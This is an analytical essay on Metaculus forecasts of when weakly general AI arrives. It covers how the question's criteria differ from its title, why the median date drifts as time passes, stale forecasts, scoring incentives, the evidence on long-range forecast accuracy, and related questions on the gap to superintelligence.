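Both enter 46%, although Ana thinks the technical problem is nearly solved and Ben gives it an even chance of being solved. If a company promised to run all four tests on its next model, Ana's forecast would rise to about 76% and Ben's would barely move.

In 2025 and 2026, real forecasters seem to have considered more than AI progress in general. Todd compared 18 months of AI progress with predictions and found that superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, had underestimated it most, along with the general public. AI experts had underestimated it too. Yet for most of that period, the median date for weakly general AI was moving later. People who took the later date as a sign that AI was slowing down were wrong.

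### The title and the criteria

Longterm Wiki describes Metaculus's AGI questions as a frequently cited barometer of beliefs about when AGI will arrive. Readers who use the questions this way often know only their titles. In one forum exchange, someone had written in a draft report that Metaculus forecasters expected AI better than humans at all relevant tasks in 2042. A reader asked how this followed from the question's criteria. The writer replied that this was what "AGI" meant, and offered to change the text.

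Defining the event differently can move a median forecast by decades. Ajeya Cotra, who was a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, had a median of 2055 for "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. When a reader asked why the Metaculus crowd expected general AI in 2035, Cotra (2021) answered in *AMA* that the crowd was probably using a weaker definition. She thought 2035 was reasonable for AI as Metaculus defined it, and that her own best guess might be even sooner.

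It is less clear whether forecasters keep to the criteria. In a 2024 forum argument, one participant called the Metaculus dates unreasonably early, citing the old limit on SAT exams and the refusals that reveal commercial chat programs to be machines. The participant suspected that forecasters were going by their feelings about AGI. Another agreed that nobody could tell which event people were forecasting, but argued that the tests could be too easy as well as too hard. Because all the tasks are short, a system could pass every test and still be unable to replace most office workers, who have to manage long projects. A very powerful system could also fail to qualify because of its refusals.

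The question page itself provides a little evidence, because users can list "key factors" that would change the date and vote on them. A copy of the Metaculus page from 30 October 2025 shows five factors. The most popular was a Chinese war over Taiwan, followed by an AI becoming an art student in Vienna, which is presumably a joke. The others concerned computing contracts, power supplies and chip exports, and the reliability of AI agents. None mentioned *Montezuma's Revenge* or any of the other tests. But few people voted on most of the factors, and those who did may not be typical of the 1,700 or so forecasters.

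The medians for the two AGI questions offer better evidence, but it is mixed. In the year to June 2026, the median for weakly general AI moved later while the median for the harder question moved earlier, which is hard to explain if all forecasters were answering the titles. In July 2026 both medians moved much earlier, as they would if forecasters were reacting to AI news in general. Most likely some forecasters apply the criteria and others respond to the title or the news. Nobody can correct for the second group, because a person who imagines a humanlike machine might enter a later date than the criteria justify, while an enthusiast might enter an earlier one.

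### The arithmetic of waiting

A median date should move later when time passes without the event happening, even if nobody has become more pessimistic. In July 2025, for example, forecasters put 25% of their probability before 28 December 2025, 25% between then and 2 May 2027, 25% between 2 May 2027 and 9 May 2030, and 25% after that.

Suppose 28 December arrives without a qualifying system. The first quarter of the probability was on dates that have now been ruled out, so 75% remains. The new median has to split the remainder in half:

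25% + (75% ÷ 2) = 62.5%

The new median is therefore the old 62.5th percentile, halfway in probability between the old median and the old upper quartile. The old median and upper quartile are 1,103 days apart. If forecasters had spread the probability evenly between them, the new median would be about 3 November 2028. Over five months, the median would have moved eighteen months later without any change in forecasters' opinions.

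Even spreading is only an approximation. The curve was probably higher near the median and lower towards 2030, which would bring the halfway point forward. One way to allow for this is to measure both dates from the day of the forecast, 18 July 2025, and take the halfway point on a logarithmic scale. The median was 653 days away and the upper quartile 1,756 days:

√(653 × 1,756) ≈ 1,071 days

This gives 23 June 2028. Waiting alone should therefore have moved the median to somewhere between June and November 2028.

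The actual median in February 2026 was 20 February 2028, almost ten months later than in July 2025. But it was four to eight months earlier than the July forecast implied if nothing happened in the meantime. Relative to that forecast, the community had become slightly more optimistic about the time remaining, although a reader could easily have taken the later date for growing pessimism.

That is the simplest interpretation, but the gap does not prove it. The estimate depends on the shape of a curve known only from three points. The group of forecasters also changed as people joined, and recent forecasts count for more. Some users may never have removed the probability they had assigned to 2025, which would have kept the median too early even if nobody was optimistic.

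The calculation also assumes that the event had not happened by December 2025, but an open question means only that nobody has ruled on it. The assumption is safe enough for 2025, because nobody appears to have published a run in which a general-purpose model came close to the video game criterion. GPT-6 Astra's run in September makes it less safe for 2026.

### Outdated forecasts

A Metaculus forecast stands until its owner changes or withdraws it. If someone gave 2024 a high probability and then stopped visiting the site, that probability stays on 2024 rather than moving to later dates, although the forecast gets less weight as newer ones arrive. When Metaculus introduced a button for reaffirming old forecasts, it acknowledged that some of them "grow stale".

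Probability on past dates makes the median too early. If 10% of the July 2025 curve had been on dates before July 2025, the median of the rest would have been the old 55th percentile. By straight-line interpolation, that percentile is in December 2027, while the original median was in May. If the share of probability on past dates is *a*, the corrected median is at the old percentile (1 + *a*) ÷ 2.

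Metaculus does not publish the outdated share, but the July 2025 curve gives some reason to suspect that part of its lower quarter was left over from old forecasts. If none of that quarter was on past dates, the probability forecasters gave the event averaged about 4.7% a month over the next five months, 1.6% a month over the sixteen months after that, and 0.7% a month over the following three years. It would be odd to think the event three times as likely in each of the next few months as in each month of the following year.

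Disagreement among forecasters could produce the same shape. Some believed that existing models already had the abilities and that a demonstration or statement might come any day, while others expected to wait many years. When the site combines their forecasts, the curve starts high and has a long tail.

The Metaculus page also showed a 0.1% chance that the event had happened before March 2020. No informed person could have believed that in July 2025, though such a small figure may come from how the software handles curves rather than from anyone's forecast.

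An old copy of a good forecast can have the same problem. The July 2026 forecast had a lower quartile of 23 September 2026, which has now passed. For a reader who is sure that no system qualified by then, the same two methods as before give a median between June and October 2028. But Astra's run is a reason to doubt that, and it is also evidence that language models can handle the game. A reader in December 2026 would be better served by a fresh forecast, if one is available, because neither the September 2027 median nor the adjusted dates reflect Astra's run, the most relevant event of the autumn.

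### Scoring a question that can stay open until 2200

Metaculus scores a forecast on a date question by the height of the forecaster's probability curve at the correct date. According to Metaculus' *Scores FAQ*, the score uses the logarithm of that height because this rewards forecasters, on average, for entering exactly what they believe. Metaculus then averages the score from the question's opening to its scheduled closing date. If the question resolves early, every day after the resolution counts as zero.

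The zeros prevent a form of cheating, though they seem unfair to a forecaster who was right. Metaculus gives the example of a question on whether a new person will land on the Moon before 2030, which can resolve early only as a yes. If only the days before resolution counted, a forecaster could enter nearly 100% at the start, when any resolution would have to be a yes, and lower the figure towards the deadline. Metaculus removes this advantage by fixing the weight of each day in advance.

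For the weak AGI question, the rule makes the rewards tiny. The question opened on 18 January 2020 and closes on 1 January 2200, almost exactly 180 years later. If it resolved to 3 September 2027, it would have been live for about 7.6 years, or 4.2% of its scheduled life. The best possible score against a "chance" forecast is 183 points. Somebody who had entered the best possible forecast on the first day and kept it until resolution would receive

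183 × 0.042 ≈ 7.7 points

The average score on questions of this type was 13 points in November 2023, for forecasts that were far from perfect.

Updating matters even less. A perfect forecast that stands for a year adds about one point, and the worst possible forecast loses about 1.3. A user with an hour to spare will nearly always earn more points on a question that closes next month, and will find out sooner how well they did. Copying the community prediction takes little effort, and Metaculus admits that it would earn decent scores on most questions, but copied forecasts add no information, however many there are.

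Some forecasters have other reasons to keep their forecasts current. They may care about the subject, discuss it in the comments, or use the forecast in their own work. The sharp move in July 2026 shows that enough of them update to shift the median when they think something has changed. The scoring rule gives forecasters no reason to enter a date they don't believe, but it rewards them very little for the effort of finding the right one.

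Metaculus can also calculate a "spot" score, which counts only the forecasts standing at one chosen time. For this question, that time was 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened. Nothing learned about language models since then would affect that score.

The zeros could also discourage honest forecasts now that a system may already have qualified. If scoring stops at the recorded date, a forecast entered in December 2026 can earn points only if that date is still to come. A user who thinks there is a 30% chance that Astra's run in September qualified would honestly put 30% on September and 70% on the future, but would score better by putting everything on the future, because the 30% cannot earn points. The published median is then closer to one that assumes no system has qualified yet, which is later than the median most readers are looking for.

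### What is known about forecasts this long

A good record on other questions would be a reason to trust the median despite these problems. Three Metaculus researchers studied the site's resolved questions about AI, including 88 with numbers or dates as answers. They used a measure that compares the whole curve with the outcome and gives a perfect forecast a score of zero. The community prediction scored 0.096, while a flat curve, which treats every answer in the range as equally likely, scored 0.172.

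The community's forecasts were clearly better than uninformed guesses, but the researchers cautioned that a good record across all AI questions does not guarantee accuracy on any particular one. They averaged the score over each question's whole life, including the final weeks, when the answer is often becoming obvious. One of them added in the comments that the community had been overconfident on the questions where it did worst, with probability curves that were too narrow.

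There is little evidence of how accurate Metaculus forecasts are years in advance. *Exploring Metaculus community predictions*, an outside analysis of data from March 2023, covers 5,335 questions with an average of 27.6 years between publication and expected resolution. Only eight yes-or-no questions had resolved with a forecast on record five years earlier. The analysis uses the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, and always answering 50% earns 0.25. The community scored 0.145 one year before resolution, on 334 questions, and 0.278 five years before, which is worse than always answering 50%. Eight questions are far too few to show that long-range forecasts are worthless, but the result does not show that they are reliable. On AI questions, the community scored 0.254 just one year before resolution, also slightly worse than always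 answering 50%, though this comes from only 13 questions.

The problem goes beyond Metaculus. *Data on forecasting accuracy across different time horizons* also notes that few public forecasts made more than about a year ahead have ever been scored. In a separate analysis, niplav found that forecasts made long before resolution are generally less accurate than later ones, but that forecasts on long-running questions are more accurate overall than those on short ones. This is probably because many long-running questions concern improbable events, so a confident "no" is usually right, but that doesn't help with a question about *when* something will happen.

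We can learn little from older forecasts, according to Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, because most were too vague to judge and few included probabilities. The weak AGI question avoids both problems but has another that the paper lists. Even a precise forecast can be hard to check when nobody has collected the necessary information, as with Astra's missing room count.

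### The countdown to superintelligence

*After a (weak) AGI is created, how many months will it be* (casens, 2021) is a related Metaculus question about the time between the weak AGI question's resolution and the first superintelligent AI. In the Metaculus copy from July 2026, the median forecast was 28.1 months, with quartiles of about 8 and 117 months.

The sum of two medians is not generally the median of the sum, so the median date for superintelligence is not necessarily January 2030, the result of adding 28.1 months to September 2027. For example, if two independent waits are each equally likely to last one, two or nine years, each has a median of two years, and the medians add up to four. But the nine equally likely totals are 2, 3, 3, 4, 10, 10, 11, 11 and 18 years, and their median is ten. Long tails like these are typical of forecasts about AI, and both Metaculus curves have them.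 The two actual waits are also unlikely to be independent, and only 357 people had forecast the second one, compared with about 1,800 for weakly general AI.

The gap also depends on the date Metaculus gives for weakly general AI, which may depend on when someone organises the tests. Suppose superintelligence arrives on 1 January 2031. The gap is 52 months if Metaculus decides that weakly general AI arrived on 1 September 2026, but 28 months if nobody demonstrates all four abilities until 1 September 2028, even if AI develops identically in both cases. A forecaster could therefore shorten the expected gap because AI is improving faster or because the tests are taking longer to organise.

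The median gap was 42.2 months in November 2024, when forecasters on casens's question also gave a 10.7% chance that it would exceed fifty years. At about that time, Barnett's similar question, *After a weak AGI is created, how many months will it be*, had a median of 19.7 months for a superintelligent "oracle", usually meaning an AI that only answers questions. If such an oracle counts as a superintelligent AI, it cannot arrive before the first superintelligent AI does, so either the two questions define superintelligence differently or their forecasters were inconsistent. By October 2025 the medians had moved in opposite directions, to 32.6 months on casens's question and 22.4 on Barnett's.

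### Which uses of the date hold up

The median date is best used as a forecast of when the Metaculus question will resolve. Someone who wants to know whether Metaculus is likely to record a qualifying system before 2030 can treat a recent copy of the forecast curve as the considered opinion of many people. The quartiles matter as much as the median for this purpose. A change of a few weeks in the median means little, because a handful of new forecasts can cause it.

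It is also reasonable to compare two readings of the median after allowing for the time that passed without the question resolving. If the median date stays the same for a year, forecasters have become more optimistic, and the same may be true if it moves later by only a few months. It helps to check the harder question at the same time, because if only the weak question's median moves, the cause is probably something about its four tests, its rules or the people forecasting it.

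The date alone cannot support claims about jobs, scientific research or human survival. In one forum debate, a poster had used the Metaculus dates to argue that AI would soon improve itself and become lethal. A critic objected that passing the four tests would not make a system dangerous. The poster argued that a single system able to do such different things would be able to do many others. The critic replied that somebody could fine-tune one language model on SAT problems, pronoun questions and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The poster accepted this, but added that nobody seemed to be doing it. The forecasters have not put a probability on whether a system that passes would be general enough to improve itself.

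The critic recommended that people worried about automated AI research forecast it directly. This is good advice but hard to follow. Metaculus has a question whose author hoped to detect AI that can design better versions of itself. It asks when an AI could build a programming system that can itself write speech-recognition software from scratch. Some commenters replied that existing models could already meet this condition by copying standard code.
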